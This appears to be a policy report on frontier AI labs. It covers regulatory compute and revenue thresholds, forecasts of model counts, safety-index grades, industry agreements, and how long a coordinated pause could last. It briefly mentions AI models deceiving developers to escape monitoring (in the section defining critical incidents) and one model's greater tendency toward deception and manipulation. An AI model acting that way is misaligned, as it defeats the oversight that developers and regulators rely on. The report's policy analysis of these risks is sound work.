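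In Gan's model, when one of several equal labs slows down a little, the others slow down too only if the prize for winning is more than N × (N − 2) times what each lab is worth without it, where N is the number of labs. Otherwise, they may speed up. The threshold is 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 15 for five. A lab that slows down is therefore less likely to get others to follow as the number of labs grows, even if the new labs are focused on safety.

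The historical evidence on this dispute is still inconclusive. Progress on the ECI accelerated soon after Anthropic first took the lead in 2024, as its critics would expect. But new training methods arrived around the same time, and OpenAI might well have developed them without a new rival. Fudenberg and Koh report, however, that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. That suggests a safety-focused lab can influence the debate, although voicing support commits a company to little.

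Companies' internal records would be better evidence. They could show whether OpenAI or Google shortened its testing because Anthropic was about to release a model, and whether either company reacted differently to releases from labs with no safety mission. Evidence that rivals adopted Anthropic's safety methods sooner than they had planned would support the founders' argument. So would cases in which Anthropic gave up substantial revenue or its place in the race to avoid a danger, and its competitors then did the same.

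SSI is harder to judge because it has no customers to lose and has published little. A breakthrough there would support its critics if it made competitors hurry or leaked to them before SSI knew how to make it safe. The founders would have a stronger case if SSI developed a safety method that worked on other companies' models and shared it with those companies.

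## How many developers the law reaches

The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois set safety duties for developers of the most advanced AI models. All four laws use training compute to decide which developers to cover, because a company can estimate it before anyone tests the model. The state laws also use revenue, so a lab that spends billions of dollars but sells little can avoid most of their requirements.

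### The four laws

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The compute threshold is only a default. EU regulators can also consider benchmark results, training data and the number of users, according to an analysis for state legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A scientific panel can also alert the regulators to risky models below the threshold.

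California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition does not depend on how the model compares with the leaders' models. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

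New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois, unlike the other two states, requires independent audits.

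| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

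The information on Illinois penalties comes from a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. In all three states, a developer must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Some duties apply to frontier developers regardless of revenue. When they release a new model, they must publish a short report covering details such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California also forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger.

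A large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and include summaries of its risk assessments in the report on each new model. Normally every three months, it must send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models in-house. In California and New York, the main civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but does not face those penalties.

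The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Stealing a model's parameters, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The state laws could still face a federal challenge. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order aimed at curbing state AI laws, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act.

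### How many models will cross the thresholds

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will exceed 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. They estimate the total compute available for training, divide it among models of different sizes and count how many exceed each threshold.

Kumar and Manning first project the compute used for all AI work. One published estimate is that it grows 3.4-fold a year, while the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. They give the lower figure three times the weight, which yields (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4, or about 4.1-fold a year. They then assume that training released models takes 40% of this compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Developers use the rest to serve customers, run experiments and so on.

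They then estimate how much of each year's training compute the largest run takes. GPT-3 took 46% in 2020, and Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022. The forecast mostly uses values between 5% and 50%. If the largest run takes 50% of a year's compute, there is enough for at most two models of that size, compared with 20 if it takes 5%.

The last step divides the compute among groups of models, each covering a tenfold range of size. In past years, each group received roughly ten times as much compute as the group below it. The group with the largest models therefore gets about 90% of the total, and the next group gets about 9%. A simulation draws models at random within each group until it has used up that group's compute. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

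Suppose developers use 10²⁷ FLOP in a year to train released models, and the largest run takes a fifth of it, or 2 × 10²⁶. The models within a factor of ten of that run use about 9 × 10²⁶ in total. If they average 6 × 10²⁵ each, there are 15 of them. If total compute quadruples and the shares stay the same, each model uses four times as much compute. There are still 15 models within a factor of ten of the largest, but most of them now exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, which few did before.

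This is why the forecast number of models above a fixed threshold climbs quickly, while the number near the largest run barely changes.

| Models | Median, 2026 | Median, 2028 | 90% interval, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total by year-end | 77 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total by year-end | 24 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP, total by year-end | 2 | 27 | 9 to 56 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 15 | 15 | 7 to 35 |

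The median in the bottom row stays between 14 and 16 in every year from 2025 to 2028.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on past years, and its 90% intervals contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023. This is a weak test because they had used data from the same years to build the model. Epoch AI's counts provide a better check. It had found 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024 and 30 by mid-April 2025. At that pace the count would have reached about 45 by the end of 2025, which matches the median forecast. Only two models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by April, compared with a forecast of seven by the end of the year. Epoch AI's own projection, published in June 2025, also shows the number of models above a given threshold accelerating.

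Kumar and Manning's forecast assumes that more companies will train at the largest scale, which now looks doubtful. They named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers that had begun to do so, but Inflection had already stopped competing, and Mistral has since fallen far behind. If fewer companies train at that scale than they expected, the forecast is probably too high.

These models are also becoming harder to count. When a developer has not published its training compute, Epoch AI identifies plausible candidates by looking for models that score at least as well as the weaker models known to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, such as the original GPT-4. But newer models such as Gemma 3 27B can outscore GPT-4 with far less compute, so a high score no longer shows that a model has crossed the threshold.

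### Models are not developers

A forecast of 165 models could mean about 21 developers if companies release an average of eight such models each, or 55 if they average three. The 15 or so models near the top each year could come from five companies that each release three.

The number of models the law covers will also differ from the forecast. Kumar and Manning point out that EU law would not cover a model available only in China, and may not cover image generators or models released before August 2025. Companies might also avoid releasing models in places with strict rules. On the other hand, the forecast leaves out companies that substantially modify someone else's model, and the EU's rules could apply to them. It relies on a database of notable models, so it probably misses some obscure ones too.

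The forecast also omits unreleased models, even though a company can become a frontier developer under the state laws as soon as it starts a large enough training run.

New York will soon provide a more direct count. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires every large developer operating in the state to file a statement of its ownership and contacts, and a new state office to publish the names of those that file. The list will not include developers below the revenue threshold.

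### Four kinds of developer

The state laws treat an incumbent, a neolab, a secretive lab and a foreign open-weight developer very differently.

| Developer | Trained above 10²⁶? | Revenue above $500 million? | State duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Almost certainly; exact figure unknown | Yes | All |
| Thinking Machines, Reflection AI | Unknown | Apparently not | Basic duties if above the compute threshold |
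| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Unknown | No | Basic duties if above the threshold, but no model report until it releases something |
| DeepSeek | Not V3; later models unclear | Unknown | None for V3 |

When Anthropic wrote in support of California's bill, it described itself as one of the developers the bill would govern. It has to meet every duty for large developers, and the EU's rules also cover its models. From 2028, Illinois will require it to hire an independent auditor every year. But the penalties are small for a company whose revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. An investigation or bad publicity would probably matter more to it than the fine.

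Thinking Machines' current models may be well below the state threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A model with about 40 billion active parameters, roughly the size of Inkling, would need more than 400 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach it, over 14 times as many as Z.ai used for GLM-5. Inkling's total compute is uncertain because reinforcement learning also counts, and the model could more easily have passed the EU's lower threshold.

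A well-funded neolab could cross the state threshold quickly. If a chip rents for $3 an hour and performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, Reflection's rent of $150 million a month would pay for 50 million chip-hours, enough for 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Using all of its chips for one run, Reflection would pass 10²⁶ in less than three weeks. It would then have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit until its revenue passed $500 million in a calendar year. Publishing a model's parameters counts as deployment, so developers of open models must also publish these basic facts.

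SSI can become a frontier developer without releasing anything, because California's definition depends on training. It would then have to report critical incidents and protect safety staff who raise concerns, but it would not have to publish a report on a model it kept in-house. Unless it had enough revenue, it also would not have to send the state its assessments of internal risks. Those assessments are meant to warn the government of dangers before a release, yet the revenue test exempts the lab whose work outsiders know least about. The EU's duties probably don't apply to SSI yet, because it has made no model available there.

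A capable model can fall below the compute thresholds. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis for the near-frontier R1, with about a third of the compute in the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the compute in the states'. If DeepSeek trained a later model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, it would become a frontier developer under California's definition, which has no exception for foreign companies. New York's law would apply if the model also ran in the state. But a state would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no business in the United States, and it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

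### Whom the revenue test spares

California's legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was pending, one of several changes meant to win over opponents. They said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Anthropic similarly argued in its letter of support that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not face unnecessary regulation.

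Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, replied that the law should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They cited the expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom set up after he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The experts advised against general tests of company size because a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model. Such tests can also cover large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

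DeepSeek, the example that both the business groups and the experts gave, is a better argument against the compute threshold than against the revenue test. DeepSeek trained V3 with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the law would not have covered it even without a revenue test.

The compute threshold already excludes most small firms, which also weakens the case for exempting them. At the same rental price of $3 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $83 million, and a company that can pay for one can usually afford to write a safety framework. The revenue test therefore mainly helps neolabs with billions of dollars in funding rather than ordinary startups. Still, SSI had fewer than 40 employees this spring, and regular reports and audits would disrupt a team that small more than they disrupt Anthropic.

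The revenue test also lags behind growth. A lab that earned $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

Investment from a big company doesn't usually make a lab large in the legal sense. The laws add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share an owner with it. SpaceX's revenue counts towards the total for Grok's developer because SpaceX owns that developer. Nvidia's revenue would count towards SSI's total only if Nvidia controlled SSI, and a minority stake normally doesn't give an investor control.

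The California Legislature concedes in the law, according to AGORA's copy, that smaller companies' models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be needed.

### Other ways to set the threshold

A regulator could tie the threshold to the frontier. Under a rule Kumar and Manning describe, it would identify the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model at least a tenth as large. It could expect to cover roughly 15 models a year, however fast compute grew. But if the largest training run grew fourfold a year, the rule would stop covering new models the size of today's largest after about 20 months. Dropping those models makes sense if the main danger comes from unprecedented abilities. If danger begins at a fixed level of capability, the rule would stop covering developers just as more of them reached that level.

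A capability test would target the danger more directly than a compute threshold. The EU's regulators can already use benchmark results to apply the law to a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. But developers only find out what a model can do after training it, and a company needs to know early whether it must prepare a safety framework. Developers can also tune a model to do well or badly on known tests.

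When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can know in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can check. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expects that the department could recommend criteria based on capabilities, but only the Legislature can adopt them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition.

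Legislators could also use a company's spending. New York's original RAISE Act combined the 10²⁶ threshold with compute costs of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The amendment replaced this with California's test. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* had pointed out that the two states might cover different companies. Reflection is a likely example, since it can spend $100 million on computing in less than a month but may take years to earn $500 million. Spending is therefore a better measure than revenue for reaching neolabs. A spending threshold would still miss developers that train as cheaply as DeepSeek did with V3.

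### What regulators would have to handle

The median forecast implies that developers will release about 32 new models above the EU's threshold in 2026 and 48 in 2028. The number of new models above the states' threshold would double from 17 to 34. If a thorough review of one model takes a specialist six months, the EU would need 16 specialists in 2026 and 24 in 2028, while a rule tied to the frontier would require about eight in either year. These specialists could earn far more at the companies whose models they review.

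Kumar and Manning say governments can cope either by hiring more staff and reducing the requirements for less risky models, or by covering fewer models. The EU's AI Office can change its compute threshold without a new law.

State agencies have less to do for each model, because the laws require them to review reports of critical incidents but not every published model report. That leaves journalists, researchers and competitors to notice a weak safety framework or a missing risk assessment. A growing number of developers would also strain the capacity of these outside reviewers.

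Illinois assigns some of the oversight to private auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to pay for an annual audit by a firm in which it has no financial interest. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit checks compliance with the law's main transparency requirements but does not certify that a model is safe.

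New York will fund its office by charging large developers proportionate shares of the cost. If several neolabs cross the compute threshold before they earn $500 million, the office will have to deal with more developers without any additional companies funding it.

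## Safety practice and agreements among a growing number of labs

Until a new lab crosses the legal thresholds, its safety practice depends on its leaders' choices and the voluntary agreements they join. The youngest labs with a public record have mostly done less on safety than the older ones, and few have joined the agreements. This would matter most if the leading companies agreed to slow down, because labs that hadn't agreed could keep catching up.

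### What the newer labs do

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities and for responding if it finds them. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) checked whether nine developers had published one. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected its evidence up to 3 June 2026.

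| Developer | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Outside testing before release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba | No | No | None reported | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | None reported | 0.65 (F) |
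| DeepSeek | No | No | None reported | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | None reported | 0.33 (F) |

The three labs founded in 2023 (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the last three places. Of the three, only xAI had a framework. It assessed Grok 4.1 against it in November 2025, so the framework existed within about 28 months of xAI's founding. Mistral and DeepSeek still had none after about three years, although Mistral had promised one in Seoul.

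xAI's safety report on Grok 4.1 was thin. It found that the model was more prone to deception and manipulation than before, but the framework set no formal limit for either. The Future of Life Institute also found no sign that xAI, or any of the four developers without a framework, had tested whether its main model could speed up AI research. The four highest-scoring developers all test for this.

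Outsiders can still test an open-weight model without the developer's help, as the British and American government institutes did with GLM-5.2. But they can only start once the model is public, and by then the developer can no longer withdraw it.

Youth alone does not explain the low scores. Anthropic ranked first although it was founded only in 2021, while Alibaba, which is far older and richer than any new lab, had neither a framework nor any reported outside testing. If age made no difference, the three youngest of the nine developers would take the last three places about once in 84 times. That suggests a link, but nine companies is a very small sample, and it is easy to find a pattern after seeing the results.

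The older companies also have serious gaps. None of the nine had hired independent experts to check its safety evaluations, and none had run a controlled trial to measure how much the graded model helps people cause harm. OpenAI gave some outside testers two to three weeks with its models, but they finished after its staff were already using GPT-5.5 widely. That testing came too late if the main danger comes from internal use.

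The index does not grade Thinking Machines, Reflection AI or Safe Superintelligence (SSI). The institute chose companies mainly by their models' rank on a public leaderboard in April 2026, before any of the three had released a general model of its own. SSI and Thinking Machines did not exist when companies signed the Seoul commitments. SSI has still released nothing that outsiders could test, so they cannot verify its promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities.

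### How far to trust the grades

Seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the area grades.

The letter grades make small differences in score look larger. OpenAI's score was 0.02 points short of a C+, and xAI's was 0.05 points short of a D-. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the experts disagreed by more than these margins.

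A bigger problem is that the index partly measures how much a company tells the institute. The five companies that answered its survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering can also raise a grade directly. For example, Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, yet it scored 5.6 out of 10 for policy quality, mostly because of its survey answers. OpenAI publishes its policy and scored 5.4. DeepSeek scored zero because the institute found no information. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

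A safety index score could be misleading in either direction for a neolab of 40 people. The lab might be careful but have nobody to write policies and answer surveys, or it might publish a polished framework that its researchers ignore. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the scores also do not certify how safely a model behaves in use.

Some indicators also reflect the institute's policy views. One is whether a company has endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Z.ai's chief executive was the only company leader who had signed it. A developer could reasonably reject the ban and still test its models well.

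The index also goes out of date quickly. It graded xAI on Grok 4.1, which was several versions older than the model that brought the company back towards the frontier in August. It left out Moonshot, which by then was the third-best developer on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Even with these weaknesses, the evidence about frameworks is useful because anyone can check whether a company has published one. It is less clear what a framework achieves. The reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and that Google DeepMind has not made clear who could halt a release against the executives' wishes. They judged xAI's limits "effectively non-binding" because xAI had not tied crossing one to a decision about release. xAI got a D for frameworks, one step above Z.ai and Alibaba, which had dedicated safety teams but no framework.

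### Who has joined the agreements

Besides the Seoul commitments, three arrangements matter most. The EU's Code of Practice is a set of guidelines that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit through which companies share research and warnings. The White House accord of September 2026 is a one-page statement on internal controls and outside audits.

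| Developer | EU Code of Practice | Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Signed | Members | Signed |
| Meta | Declined | Member | Signed |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Not a member | Signed |
| Mistral | Signed | Not a member | Did not sign |
| Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek | No public position | Not members | Did not sign |

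Amazon and Microsoft are the Forum's other two members, and Nvidia is the accord's sixth signatory. No neolab was in the Forum in June 2025 or among the accord's first signatories. Amazon and Meta were the last to join the Forum, in May 2024, and it lists no announcement of a new member between then and February 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum is deliberately selective. According to its *Membership* page, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and have a safety review that can delay or suspend a release. Finally, it must support outside safety research and help fund the Forum for at least three years. Mistral and DeepSeek would probably fail the requirement for published guidelines as long as they have no framework, and a neolab that has never trained a large model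 might fail the requirement to show frontier capability.

These rules help members trust each other, which matters because they share sensitive information. Under an agreement announced in March 2025, member companies tell each other about flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and newly found abilities that could cause large-scale harm. In February 2026 the Forum said members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had taken part or what they had shared.

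A lab outside the Forum may never hear about a flaw that also affects its model. The labs with the weakest safety practice are also the least likely to qualify for membership. Admitting every lab would make leaks more likely, but the Forum could pass on selected warnings to those that don't qualify.

New signatories commit to less under the White House accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator checks the safeguards, and a committee of independent board members oversees the whole system.

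Carrying out the third layer would be a real change for the signatories, because none of the AI developers among them had an independent review of its safety evaluations in June. The fourth layer would change Meta in particular, since reviewers found that Meta's framework gave its board no power over releases. But nobody can enforce the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, so each company can choose an undemanding auditor. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which governments might later write into law.

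The signatories also helped write the terms. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg proposed the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony but did not sign, which matters because both rent out computing power to other companies.

Signing an agreement is weak evidence of good safety practice. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code and still came last in the index. A neolab that joined the accord would reveal little about its practice until it named an auditor and published the auditor's findings.

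### How long a pause could last

If the six signatories stopped improving their models and the best non-signatory kept its pace, it would catch up in as many months as it was behind. That would take 4 months at Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models in early 2026, or 7 months at its average lag for Chinese models from 2023 to 2025.

If every leading US lab had stopped on 23 April 2026, Moonshot would have needed about seven months to catch up at its recent rate of improvement. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro that day with an ECI score of 159.4, almost 8 points above the 151.6 scored by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was released three days earlier. Moonshot's best score had risen by 6 points in the previous five and a half months, or about 1.1 points a month. Z.ai was further behind but improving faster, and would have needed just under seven months. The scores have margins of error of several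 points, so these estimates could be off by months.

A more general formula allows for outsiders that speed up or slow down and for members that only slow down:

months until level = lag in months / (outsider's pace − members' pace)

Each pace is a fraction of the frontier's usual speed. If the outsider is no faster than the members, it never draws level.

| Members' pace | Best outsider's pace | If 4 months behind | If 7 months behind |
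|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 150% | 2.7 months | 4.7 months |
| Full pause | 100% | 4 months | 7 months |
| Full pause | 75% | 5.3 months | 9.3 months |
| Full pause | 50% | 8 months | 14 months |
| Half speed | 100% | 8 months | 14 months |
| Half speed | 75% | 16 months | 28 months |
| Half speed | 50% | Never | Never |

A pause could speed up a lab that hasn't joined it. Researchers who disagree with the pause could leave member labs for the outsider, and California law would let them start immediately. Members might rent it their idle chips, and customers might switch to it. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after its release. After customers lost access to Anthropic's models, Reflection's business benefited from growing interest in open models. A rule that restrains only the leaders can therefore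 give outsiders revenue to spend on research.

On the other hand, outsiders would lose a source of help if the members released nothing new. The effect depends on how much outsiders gain from distillation, and specialists disagree about how much that is. If a quarter of an outsider's progress comes from training on the leaders' latest models, a pause of 4 months stretches to 5.3 months, and if half does, it stretches to 8. Members would delay this effect if they kept selling their existing models, because an outsider could keep learning from those models until its own was about as good.

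An outsider also has to invent more for itself as it nears the frontier. It might catch up quickly and then progress slowly, so the members would not necessarily have to resume at full speed.

The delay to a dangerous capability can be longer than the time the outsider takes to draw level. Suppose the frontier would normally reach that capability in 12 months and the best outsider is 4 months behind. If the members stop for good and the outsider keeps its usual pace, it reaches the capability after 16 months, a delay of 4. If the outsider moves at half its usual pace, it draws level after 8 months but reaches the capability after 32, a delay of 20. Halving the outsider's speed therefore adds 16 months to the delay, far more than the members' 4-month lead would suggest.

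Estimates of how long a pause can last are less reliable when more labs are outside it, because the pause ends when the fastest of them catches up. A single release can close much of a gap, as DeepSeek's R1 did in January 2025. If each outside lab had an independent 5% chance of such a leap during a pause, the chance of at least one leap would be 14% with three outside labs and 40% with ten.

### Promises to pause and their conditions

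The same reasoning has shaped the leading companies' policies. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached a dangerous level. Anthropic drew the sharpest criticism for its change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

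Pausing alone would have gained Anthropic very little time against its nearest rival. In June 2026, its Fable 5 was less than three weeks ahead of OpenAI's best model on one edition of the ECI and slightly behind on another. A condition that requires a significant lead would therefore rarely hold for public models, although Anthropic may have a larger lead with its internal models. All six signatories could pause together for several months, which is the best argument for agreements between companies.

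One of the index's reviewers argued that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If every company may relax its rules when competitors do, each can cite another to justify doing so, and the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. New labs make this worse by giving existing companies more competitors to cite. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) argues that the voluntary system started to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

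A company that pauses alone also reduces the risk from its own models, which the argument about lost time leaves out. If one of five developers that each have a 2% chance of a harmful release stops, and the others do not change, the chance of at least one harmful release falls from 9.6% to 7.8%. A competitor's progress doesn't cancel that benefit unless the pause makes competitors more reckless or gives the lead to a less careful company. The case for Anthropic's condition is therefore strongest if the company would have used its lead to make advanced AI safer, and weakest if the danger comes from accidents with its own models.

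Companies have been more willing to endorse a pause that everyone joins. Anthropic and OpenAI did so in the first half of 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support one. In September, rival leaders also supported Dario Amodei's call for slower development. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, asked for more coordination between companies and governments because he thought competition made it harder to put safety first.

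The Future of Life Institute criticises the earlier endorsements for their conditions. Each company would pause only if well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, paused at the same time on identical terms that outsiders could verify. The proposals also didn't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A company can support such a plan without giving anything up, since it may never have to act on it.

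The condition about China has a practical basis, though. In early August 2026, ten developers had a model at or above GPT-5's level. Five of them had signed or would soon sign the accord, and four were Chinese (Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai). If those four had joined a pause, the best remaining outsider among tested developers would have been Thinking Machines, a neolab almost ten months behind. A pause that might otherwise last 4 to 7 months could then last about ten, with the limit set by Thinking Machines' lag.

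### Whether suppliers could bring outsiders in

Leading companies might not need every neolab to sign an agreement if suppliers of chips and computing power attached its conditions to their contracts. Nvidia and Google, which supply most of the neolabs that have large computing deals, both signed the accord. So did Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns xAI and rents chips to Reflection. The signatories already control much of the computing power these labs depend on.

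A supplier could require a lab to publish a safety framework before receiving a large cluster, to report serious incidents, and to give outside evaluators access to a model before release. It could also ask for advance notice of very large training runs, since a lab like Reflection could pass the states' compute threshold within weeks. During an agreed pause, a supplier could limit how many chips a lab uses for training while letting it continue to serve its customers.

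Cloud companies have more leverage than chipmakers. A company that rents out chips can see how many are running and can switch them off if the contract allows. Nvidia can delay future deliveries, but it has much less control over chips already in a customer's own building. Even a cloud company would struggle to tell training from other heavy use without inspecting a lab's work, which the lab would want to keep secret.

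The conditions would also have to cover nearly every supplier. SSI has arranged to use both Nvidia's and Google's chips, so it could move work to the other if only one imposed rules. Amazon, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD sent leaders to the White House, according to Hindustan Times, but none of the three signed. A lab that disliked Google's terms might buy from one of them instead.

Supplier rules would do little to lengthen a pause while the strongest outsiders are Chinese. Moonshot and Alibaba would limit a pause to 4 to 7 months whether or not Thinking Machines stopped training. US export controls already restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and DeepSeek reached the top tier despite them. But supplier rules would be much more valuable if Chinese developers joined the pause. If the rules then restrained the neolabs as well, the strongest remaining outsider in the August scores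 would be Mistral, about 16 months behind. The pause could last roughly six months longer than if Thinking Machines kept training.

Suppliers' investments complicate this role. Nvidia has invested in SSI, so a rule that slowed the lab would reduce Nvidia's chip sales and could lower the value of its stake. Nvidia might therefore enforce the rule gently or find reasons to make an exception. But Nvidia may know more about SSI's progress than any regulator does, because it has access to the lab's research. A supplier without a stake would have less reason to be lenient but would probably know less about the lab.

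Google has the opposite conflict of interest. It competes with the labs it supplies, so it could use safety conditions to delay a rival or learn its plans. SpaceX, which develops Grok, has the same conflict with Reflection and can already end Reflection's lease at short notice. A small lab would have good reason to distrust a safety rule that its competitor wrote and enforced.

Competition authorities might also object if a few dominant companies agreed on whom to supply. An independent body could reduce both problems by appointing the inspectors and writing one set of conditions for all large customers, including the suppliers' own AI teams. Suppliers would then only carry out its decisions. The accord creates no such body, so companies that have invested in the neolabs, or whose models compete with theirs, would decide which neolabs had met the standard.
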